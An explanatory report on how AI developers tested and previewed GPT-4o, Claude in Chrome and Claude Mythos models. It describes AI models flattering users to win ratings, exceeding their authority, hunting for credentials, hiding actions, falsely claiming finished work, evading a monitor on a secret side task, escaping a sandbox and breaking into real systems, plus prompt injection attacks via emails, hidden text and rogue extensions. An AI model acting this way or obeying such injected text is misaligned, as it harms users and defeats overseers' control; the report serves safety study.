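For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of a user. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

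An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.68 to 0.50. A change that cuts this weight to 65% still leaves the honest reply ahead, so a team testing that change alone sees nothing wrong. Three such changes together cut the weight to 35%, and the flattering reply wins by about 0.73 to 0.64.

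OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff who investigated blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges users had liked. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI did not publish tests that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

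According to the newsletter Interconnects, sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, which may explain why users' ratings favour flattery. For example, someone who has just described their business plan to ChatGPT is a poor judge of whether it praised the plan too much.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the update.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
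|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to expert staff | Some said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

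None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI may not have red teamed the update separately. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and expected this update to be fairly subtle. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what red teamers would have missed, and anyone told to look for flattery could probably have found it in minutes.

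Accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. A team member said the model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal finding. If the employees are right, though, the testers had identified the fault before launch and their warning was more serious than "slightly off" suggests.

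OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". There was some reason for the decision, since a few experienced testers can dislike a new style that most customers enjoy. But the testers objected that the model's responses were aimed too much at pleasing customers, and good ratings from customers didn't rule that out.

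In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should give its expert testers a veto. If the testers collectively think something is wrong, he says, whoever wants to launch should have to find out why and persuade them.

### Why more test users would not have helped

In its accounts, OpenAI does not give the size or length of the A/B test. A larger test would have reduced random error, but it could not have corrected a measure that counted the failure as a success. If users give more thumbs-ups to a flattering model, adding users only makes its lead look more certain.

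Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this preference directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their life with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that treated their behaviour as justified or one that treated it as unjustified.

According to a 2025 preprint of the study, people who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. On a seven-point scale, the difference in rated quality was 0.46 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. Four times as many participants would have roughly halved the width of that interval, making it more certain that people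 rated the sycophantic version higher.

The participants also had trouble recognising sycophancy. The two groups called their chatbot objective or fair about equally often. But the experiment probably overstates how much people prefer flattery to balanced advice. The researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have just disliked being condemned.

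Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Users gave higher ratings than average to conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which people handed Claude moral judgments or personal decisions.

Ratings stayed above average even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. They fell well below average when users had acted on its advice in ways that did not reflect their own values, often because those users had already expressed regret. So users can report harm with a thumbs-down, but only after they notice it. The study is observational, so it can't show how the same people would have rated a better reply.

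Anthropic's researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and helps train chatbots. They had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, it did not strongly favour or discourage the worrying kind of reply. Raw thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to its training, seem to favour such replies more than this model did.

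Training that used thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o better at earning them, and the A/B test then counted them as evidence of improvement. Daily return was also a flawed measure, since people may come back to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have become dependent on it.

Users found the problem within days of the public release because they could describe it in words and show each other examples. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9.5% of the user discussions it covers expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, while some users valued the behaviour as support. As with Bing, a good average rating could hide a minority's serious concern.

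### A known problem without a test

Sycophancy was a known problem before the update. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for the behaviour in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company had also written a rule against sycophancy into its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, but had not made checking for it a condition of launch.

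Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, welcomed its admission that it had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he hoped OpenAI would now have evaluations for every goal in the Model Spec. That policy would have required a sycophancy test before the April update. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler also asks what such a test would have shown.

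Tests for one kind of sycophancy can miss another. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly measured agreement with a stated claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A person who says they have stopped their medication isn't making that kind of claim, so a model that corrects the error about France could still applaud their decision.

Cheng and colleagues measured this second behaviour using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the 11 AI models tested sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update.

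A poor score on such a test would therefore not have singled out the April update. OpenAI would have needed to compare the score with those of earlier versions and decide in advance how bad a score would stop a launch. Even a comparison with the previous version could have been misleading. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and one of them was the March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

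### Harms that build over weeks

In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply just after reading it, so it can miss emotional reliance, a person's dependence on a chatbot for comfort or decisions, which can grow through many replies that each seem kind.

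OpenAI had seen signs of this years earlier. Replika, one of the companies that piloted GPT-3, let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

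In 2024, red teamers testing ChatGPT's new voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. The voice mode prompted OpenAI to study users' emotional wellbeing with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more.

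The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, because it was available for only a few days. Altman had already received strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

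In August, the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

That month OpenAI also made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that it reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI then examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse.

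New tests also found serious weaknesses in GPT-5 after OpenAI had released it as an improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August version with one from October 3. The share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies, as judged by another AI model, rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health. As with Astra's safety tests, the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI had also designed the October update to improve responses to distress, so the gain may be smaller in situations unlike the test.

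Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared the models, found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over longer conversations. OpenAI told the Times that it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations. It has also tested "safety summaries" that give the model relevant context, initially for cases of self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI calls recognising risks that only become clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

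### What OpenAI did about its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and, "in some cases", let interested users opt in to an alpha phase and give direct feedback before release.

The clearest progress by 2026 was in testing. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. By September 2026, some behaviour checks, such as the alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra, could also affect release decisions, but this doesn't establish that a sycophantic personality alone would stop a release.

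OpenAI does not appear to have reported running an alpha phase or named a launch that it blocked for sycophancy. It could have run an alpha phase or blocked a launch without publicizing it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

An alpha could have let users explain what bothered them, but it would also have attracted people who already liked ChatGPT. Mowshowitz adds that an alpha is in many ways a release, so OpenAI should not give users a model it would otherwise consider too unsafe to launch.

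OpenAI also remained under pressure to increase usage. Some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

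## Claude in Chrome, 2025 to 2026: a preview meant to find attacks

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 paying customers a browser extension that let its model Claude operate Google Chrome for them. Its testers had already shown that text in an email could make Claude act against its user. OpenAI had not measured sycophancy when it tested its GPT-4o update, but Anthropic had already identified such attacks as its main concern, and it ran the pilot partly to find new forms of them.

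### How an email can redirect an agent

A browser agent repeatedly takes a screenshot or reads the page, chooses an action such as clicking a link or filling in a form, carries it out and looks at the result. Claude does this in the user's own browser, where they are often logged in to email, a calendar and work accounts.

Prompt injection works because the agent has to read text written by strangers and may mistake some of it for instructions from its user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which Claude, while going through an inbox, read a message that seemed to be from the user's employer. It contained instructions to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene" and a claim that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added new defences, Claude recognised the message as probable phishing and ignored it.

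In November 2025, Anthropic gave two reasons why browsing increases the risk of prompt injection. Any web page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and an agent that can click, type and download gives the attacker many ways to do harm. Some attacks are invisible to the user, for example when they are written in white text on a white background.

### The tests before the pilot

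Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic also built a "challenge" set from four browser-specific types of attack, including form fields that people can't see and text in a tab's title. On that set, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

The 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made. The smallest set that could produce 35.7% is 14 attempts with five successes. With that few attempts, a true success rate of almost 20% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

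As with Astra's injection test, the harm to users would depend on how often they encountered attacks. Suppose one page in a million carried an attack like those in the main test, and 11.2% of these attacks succeeded. An attacker would then take control about once in nine million pages. If one page in a thousand carried an attack, it would happen about once in 9,000.

The tests may also have overstated the danger to a careful user, because Anthropic ran them all in an "autonomous mode" in which Claude took most actions without asking. In the normal mode, Claude asked for confirmation before it published or bought anything or shared personal data. That would have stopped some of the attacks if users read the requests before approving them.

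One attack in nine is still a high rate for software with access to someone's email. Two days before the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison had written that he expected the idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

### Who took part, and what they could do

The first users were subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). They volunteered through a waitlist. Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial, adult and pirated-content sites. It also advised users to start with sites they trusted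 and to keep Claude away from legal and medical information.

Anthropic's staff had already used early versions to schedule meetings, draft emails and file expense reports. But the company argued that internal testing could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. Attackers also keep inventing new methods. Anthropic planned to use what it found in the pilot to train its models and classifiers and to design better permission controls.

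The argument is sound for requests and websites but weaker for attacks, because the precautions that protected the volunteers also kept them off the sites where attacks were most likely or most profitable. A product with 1,000 users was also too small to attract many criminals.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record that the pilot reached 10,000 users on September 16, the rest of the waitlist on September 29, all Max subscribers on November 24 and all paying subscribers on December 18. Anthropic called the last two stages a beta, but it no longer selected users for them, so the limited preview had lasted about three months.

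The product also changed at almost every stage. In September Claude became able to work for longer and across several tabs, and the default model changed twice in the autumn. From November users could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without asking again. Evidence from the first 1,000 users was therefore only a partial guide to the extension that millions later installed.

### A library of attacks

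Anthropic declared the extension generally available in August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a library of attacks that the company had been building in the meantime from its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use. Whenever a new attack succeeded against a current model, Anthropic added it to the library, which it used to train later models and the safeguards around them.

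By general release, Claude in Chrome had two main safeguards besides the model's own training. Programs called probes scan what Claude reads, such as a page or an email, and warn Claude if they detect a likely injection. A classifier then checks each action Claude is about to take against the user's original request and blocks any action that doesn't match.

This classifier also allowed Anthropic to let Claude act without approval for every step, which had been an experimental option in August 2025. Removing that human check offset some of the reduction in risk from better defences.

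### Tests that wear out

The November 2025 results came from an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts at each test environment. When Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, ran with improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks it encountered succeeded. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk, but the progress informed its decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers.

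By August 2026 no attack in Anthropic's original evaluation worked on its newest models, even with the probes and classifiers switched off. The company replaced the evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red teamers.

| Test | Model | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Improved set of November 2025 | 1.4% |
| Red teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
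| Red teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Red teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Red teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Opus 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Red teamers' attacks, August 2026 | Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

Anthropic widened access based on a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with November's safeguards. In a newer test, better attacks beat much the same defences about one time in six. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic had changed its grading and ran the newer test in Cowork, another of its agent products. Still, a twelvefold difference suggests that November's low figure depended heavily on the choice of attacks.

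In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The harder test uses 129 environments that Anthropic keeps out of training, and the attacker gets 10 attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with at least one success in 11 environments, or 8.5% of the total. The 8.5% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying.

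The safeguards made an even bigger difference to an older model, Opus 4.8, where 31.5% of attempts succeeded without them and one of 1,290 succeeded with them. That is strong evidence that the newer safeguards stop this set of attacks. But the harder test is also becoming less useful, because once every recent model scores at or near zero with safeguards on, the test can't show whether the next version is any safer.

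Anthropic argues that its tests are generous to attackers in one respect, since a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. But there are many real attackers, and they can use methods that aren't in the library. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the company's current advice to users, acknowledges that new attacks may fall outside Anthropic's evaluations.

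### What the pilot contributed

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks it first saw among pilot users. "Real-world monitoring" is one of the library's three sources, but the company doesn't say how many attacks came from any of them, so readers can't separate what the pilot found from what paid red teamers found.

The safeguards improved during the pilot. On the November test, attacks against an older model, Sonnet 4, succeeded 10.7% of the time with the original safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. But when Anthropic described the work behind its progress that month, it listed training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert red teaming. It said that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. It did not mention any attacks that pilot users had reported.

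Pilot users may have had little to report, because someone whose agent follows instructions in invisible text may notice only a missing email, or nothing at all. In Bing's preview, by contrast, a tester could see at once that the chatbot was insulting him. Finding injections in ordinary use therefore depends mostly on the developer's monitoring, and a monitor trained on known attacks is likely to miss the unfamiliar ones the pilot was supposed to find.

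The pilot was probably better at showing what harmless browsing looks like. A classifier that blocked every email containing the word "delete" would do well in a test made up of attacks, but it would block so many harmless emails that users would soon switch it off. To measure false alarms, Anthropic needed many ordinary pages and requests, which red teamers don't produce. Its general release announcement gives many attack success rates but no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't check whether the pilot helped here either.

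In other cases, Anthropic has reported what pilot users noticed. The Opus 5 system card lists complaints from people who tried early versions of the model, such as that it made overconfident claims and later retracted them. According to the card, none of the themes was completely new. A similar list for the Chrome pilot, with the date and source of each new attack, would show whether real use revealed any attacks before the red team found them.

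### Flaws in the software around the model

Outside researchers also found serious weaknesses unrelated to Claude's ability to recognise a suspicious email. On December 26, 2025, eight days after Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers, the security company Koi reported that any website could send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The user only had to visit the page. The extension trusted too wide a range of web addresses, and one of them hosted another company's faulty software. Koi put the number of the extension's users at more than three million. Anthropic fixed the extension within three weeks.

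In April 2026 another security company, LayerX, found that any other extension in the same browser, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude orders. Its researchers used this to share a private file, send an email and copy source code. They could also forge the user's approval, which defeated the confirmations Anthropic had relied on since the pilot. Anthropic replied that it already knew about the problem. Its fix in May added approval steps, but LayerX got around those too.

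Manifold Security reported a narrower version of the flaw that month. Another extension could no longer give Claude arbitrary orders, but it could trigger a few fixed tasks, including ones that read the user's email and calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the version available in July and confirmed that the weakness remained. It worked the same way with every Claude model the user could choose because, according to the publication, the bug was in the extension rather than the model.

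Anthropic's injection tests could not have caught these flaws, however many attacks they included, because they tested whether Claude would treat malicious text in a page or email as a command. With these flaws, the extension itself passed the attacker's command to Claude as the user's request, so a model that followed it would be working as intended. The newer safeguards would probably work poorly here for the same reason, since the probes scan web content and the classifier compares Claude's actions with a request that the attacker wrote.

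Ordinary pilot users were unlikely to find such flaws either. The researchers found them by examining the extension's code and communications, which anyone with a copy could do. Anthropic could have commissioned the same work before the pilot, because checking who sent a command is a standard part of a software security review. The reports don't show when each flaw appeared, so Anthropic may have introduced some of them with later features.

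These companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in alarming findings. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not show that criminals had used them, and most of the attacks worked only if the user had already installed a malicious extension. But the problem continued after the beta and also affected other companies' products. In September 2026, a month after general release, the researcher Gal Weizman showed that one malicious extension could take over the AI agents in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome (Trent, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, 2026). In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described how a browser extension could run code on a user's computer through Dispatch, another Claude product, which Anthropic was already retiring.

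## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: failures first seen in internal use

Anthropic ran its Chrome pilot mainly to study attacks from outside. With its next large jump in capability, the company also had to consider what an agent might do to Anthropic's own computers without being attacked. Staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in their daily work on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive security work and announced that it would not release it generally.

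In those six weeks, staff saw reckless behaviour that a review before internal use had missed. But Anthropic restricted the model because of the hacking skill it showed in tests.

### The 24-hour review

Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as the checks during training looked good. Staff could then use early versions as coding agents, sometimes in an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves most actions instead of a person.

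Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour testing period that Anthropic added because the model had improved so much in training. During that period, only a small group could test the first usable version, and nobody could use it as an agent in ordinary work. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and interpretability (what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks in parallel.

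In one audit, another AI model invented scenarios and tried to draw bad behaviour out of Mythos Preview. The team repeated the audit after suppressing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The team also ran Mythos Preview on a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

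The model refused to attempt these thefts, even under pressure. The team found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. But the team also found that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The model sometimes claimed to have done work it hadn't done, and it knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard mathematical problems.

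### What staff saw afterwards

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Typically the model had a legitimate task, met an obstacle and took a step that nobody had authorised. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In other incidents it searched for passwords and other credentials that nobody had given it, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done.

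Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. Its automated monitoring of internal use gives a rough idea of how rare the behaviour was.

| Behaviour | Rate found by monitoring | In the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Below 1 in 10,000 completions | Less common |
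| Clear dishonesty | Below 1 in 500,000 completions | No clear case |
| Putting confidential material on pages outsiders could open | Below 1 in 500,000 completions | Still occurred |
| Clear cover-ups | Below 1 in 1,000,000 coding transcripts | No clear case |

A completion is one stretch of model output. A long task contains many completions, so the share of tasks affected would be higher than the share of completions. The monitoring also missed some incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report published with the system card, describes two occasions when the model accidentally deleted many running jobs. The monitoring's first stage flagged both, but the second stage did not pass them on to researchers.

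In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher running the test. The model did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Testing could therefore provoke reckless behaviour when the simulated user asked for the first step, but in internal use the model sometimes took that step on its own.

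A small pilot with outside partners before April produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. The partners probably used the model far less than Anthropic's staff did.

### Why the review missed them

In a retrospective, Anthropic concluded that its review had not tested the model hard enough on long tasks. The AI auditor has to invent everything the tested model sees, and hours of work on a networked computer are hard to simulate. Many of the worst behaviours were also so rare that finding them would have taken a large number of transcripts. The short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant problems.

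Limiting the review to a small group of testers made it safe but less informative, because a small group can't produce the variety of tasks that a whole company does. The review couldn't include the whole company because it was supposed to happen before company-wide access.

Anthropic did have some warning from training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download data that would make its task easier, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. In about 0.2%, a monitoring tool flagged it for seeking more access after being blocked. This concerned Anthropic, but it did not know whether the behaviour would carry over to real work. These figures cover much of the training process, so some of the evidence may date from after February 24. Still, one episode in 500 isn't very rare, and an early sign of the problem would have justified testing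 the model on tasks it could finish only by breaking a rule.

A better score on a test that isolated the model's choices might still have misled Anthropic. On every such test, all versions of Mythos Preview that staff used looked safer than Opus 4.6. But because the model was reliable, staff gave it more access and checked on it less often. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. A test can measure how often a model makes a bad choice, but the damage from that choice depends on the model's access and supervision, which staff decided only after working with it.

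### Internal use as a form of preview

Internal use has one clear advantage over a test because the work is real. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. In its risk report, Anthropic therefore relies on internal use as its main protection against a model that behaves better in tests, but acknowledges that staff give the model less varied and less hostile work than a purpose-built test would.

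In one Anthropic exercise, researchers trained a model to start putting faults into code once someone had used it several times with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed the problem, although audits had caught the misbehaving models in three earlier exercises. Ordinary internal use would not have triggered the behaviour either, because staff weren't using models in that way. Anthropic's monitoring could recognise the behaviour only once it occurred.

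Anthropic's employees are also an unusual sample of users because they know the model's common mistakes and have reason to check its work. Their use would be unlikely to reveal problems like those that people in distress had with GPT-4o.

The incidents gave Anthropic material for better tests. Its auditor can now start from copies of real sessions that went wrong and let the model use real tools on isolated computers. In another test, researchers cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue. A third test gives the model a difficult task, little time and nobody to ask, and simulates the results of each action. The final version took a destructive step in 0.3% of these cases, less often than any earlier model. This is good evidence of progress on failures like those Anthropic had already seen, but a model that was reckless in a new way could score just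 as well.

Internal use also doesn't always lead to a release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses two models that Anthropic described in August 2026. The company intended the more capable one for internal use only and did not expect to deploy the other widely, even among staff. Models like these may never have a preview release that could reveal failures employees missed.

### The tests that determined who got access

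Anthropic measured the model's hacking ability before it gave any partner access through the April programme. It began with Cybench, a public set of exercises in which a model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, so the benchmark could no longer show how capable the model was.

Tests on real software were more informative. Anthropic had earlier used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, but the model had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task into a 250-trial test. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and could exploit four of them to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it did not show that Mythos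 Preview could take over a fully protected copy of Firefox.

Mythos Preview also needed little human guidance to find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In outside testing, an early version was the first frontier model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a job the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date isolated computer. The testers treated their results as a minimum estimate of its ability because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

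Because of these findings, Anthropic limited the release to a small number of partners. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, did not require this.

Testing was much better at revealing the model's ability to carry out attacks than it had been at revealing recklessness. The testers knew what they were looking for and could easily check whether an attack had succeeded. A single working attack also proves that a model has the ability, even if most users would never ask for one. If Anthropic had relied on a public preview to discover this ability, a criminal might have found it first.

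### What the partners learned

Anthropic called the partner release Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations that maintain important software could use the model, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo.

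Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to its figures, the work slowed quickly once people had to take over.

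| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws whose severity only Claude had rated. Of the flaws that people checked, 91% were real and 62% were serious, which supports much of what the model reported. Anthropic gives no equivalent figures for all the flaws its partners found in their own software.

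The 75 patches understate how many flaws maintainers would eventually fix. Many reported flaws were still within the usual 90 days before they become public, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches that were never announced. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also short of time. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

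Tests had shown that Mythos Preview could find flaws, and the partner release showed how much faster it could find them than people could verify and patch them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. It also said Anthropic would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and distributing the patches.

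Glasswing was less useful for finding failures in the model. Anthropic chose organisations with a strong interest in defence and restricted what they could do, so their experience is poor evidence of how the public would use or misuse the model.

### Users who were not partners

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to the model without Anthropic's permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen. The group had used the model regularly since then, but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

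Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Tech Brew (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "no evidence" of an effect on its own systems.

Nobody has reported serious harm from this access. But Anthropic was relying on vetting and monitoring instead of blocking dangerous requests, and the vetting appears to have failed on the first day. More testing of the model would not have revealed that a contractor could let other people use it.

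### Rebuilding a real incident

Even after Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, its tests missed more serious recklessness in a later model, Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of the same new model.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It later found a fourth, from January. One outside company had built all the evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

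Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 systems installed the software. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Anthropic regularly runs evaluations of this kind before a release, so the evidence was in its own test records, but it found the first three incidents only after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its alignment tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed clues about whether the systems were real.

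In its later assessment, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The difference suggests that the newer models are less reckless. The percentages don't predict how often any of the models would cause harm in real use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions arise in practice.

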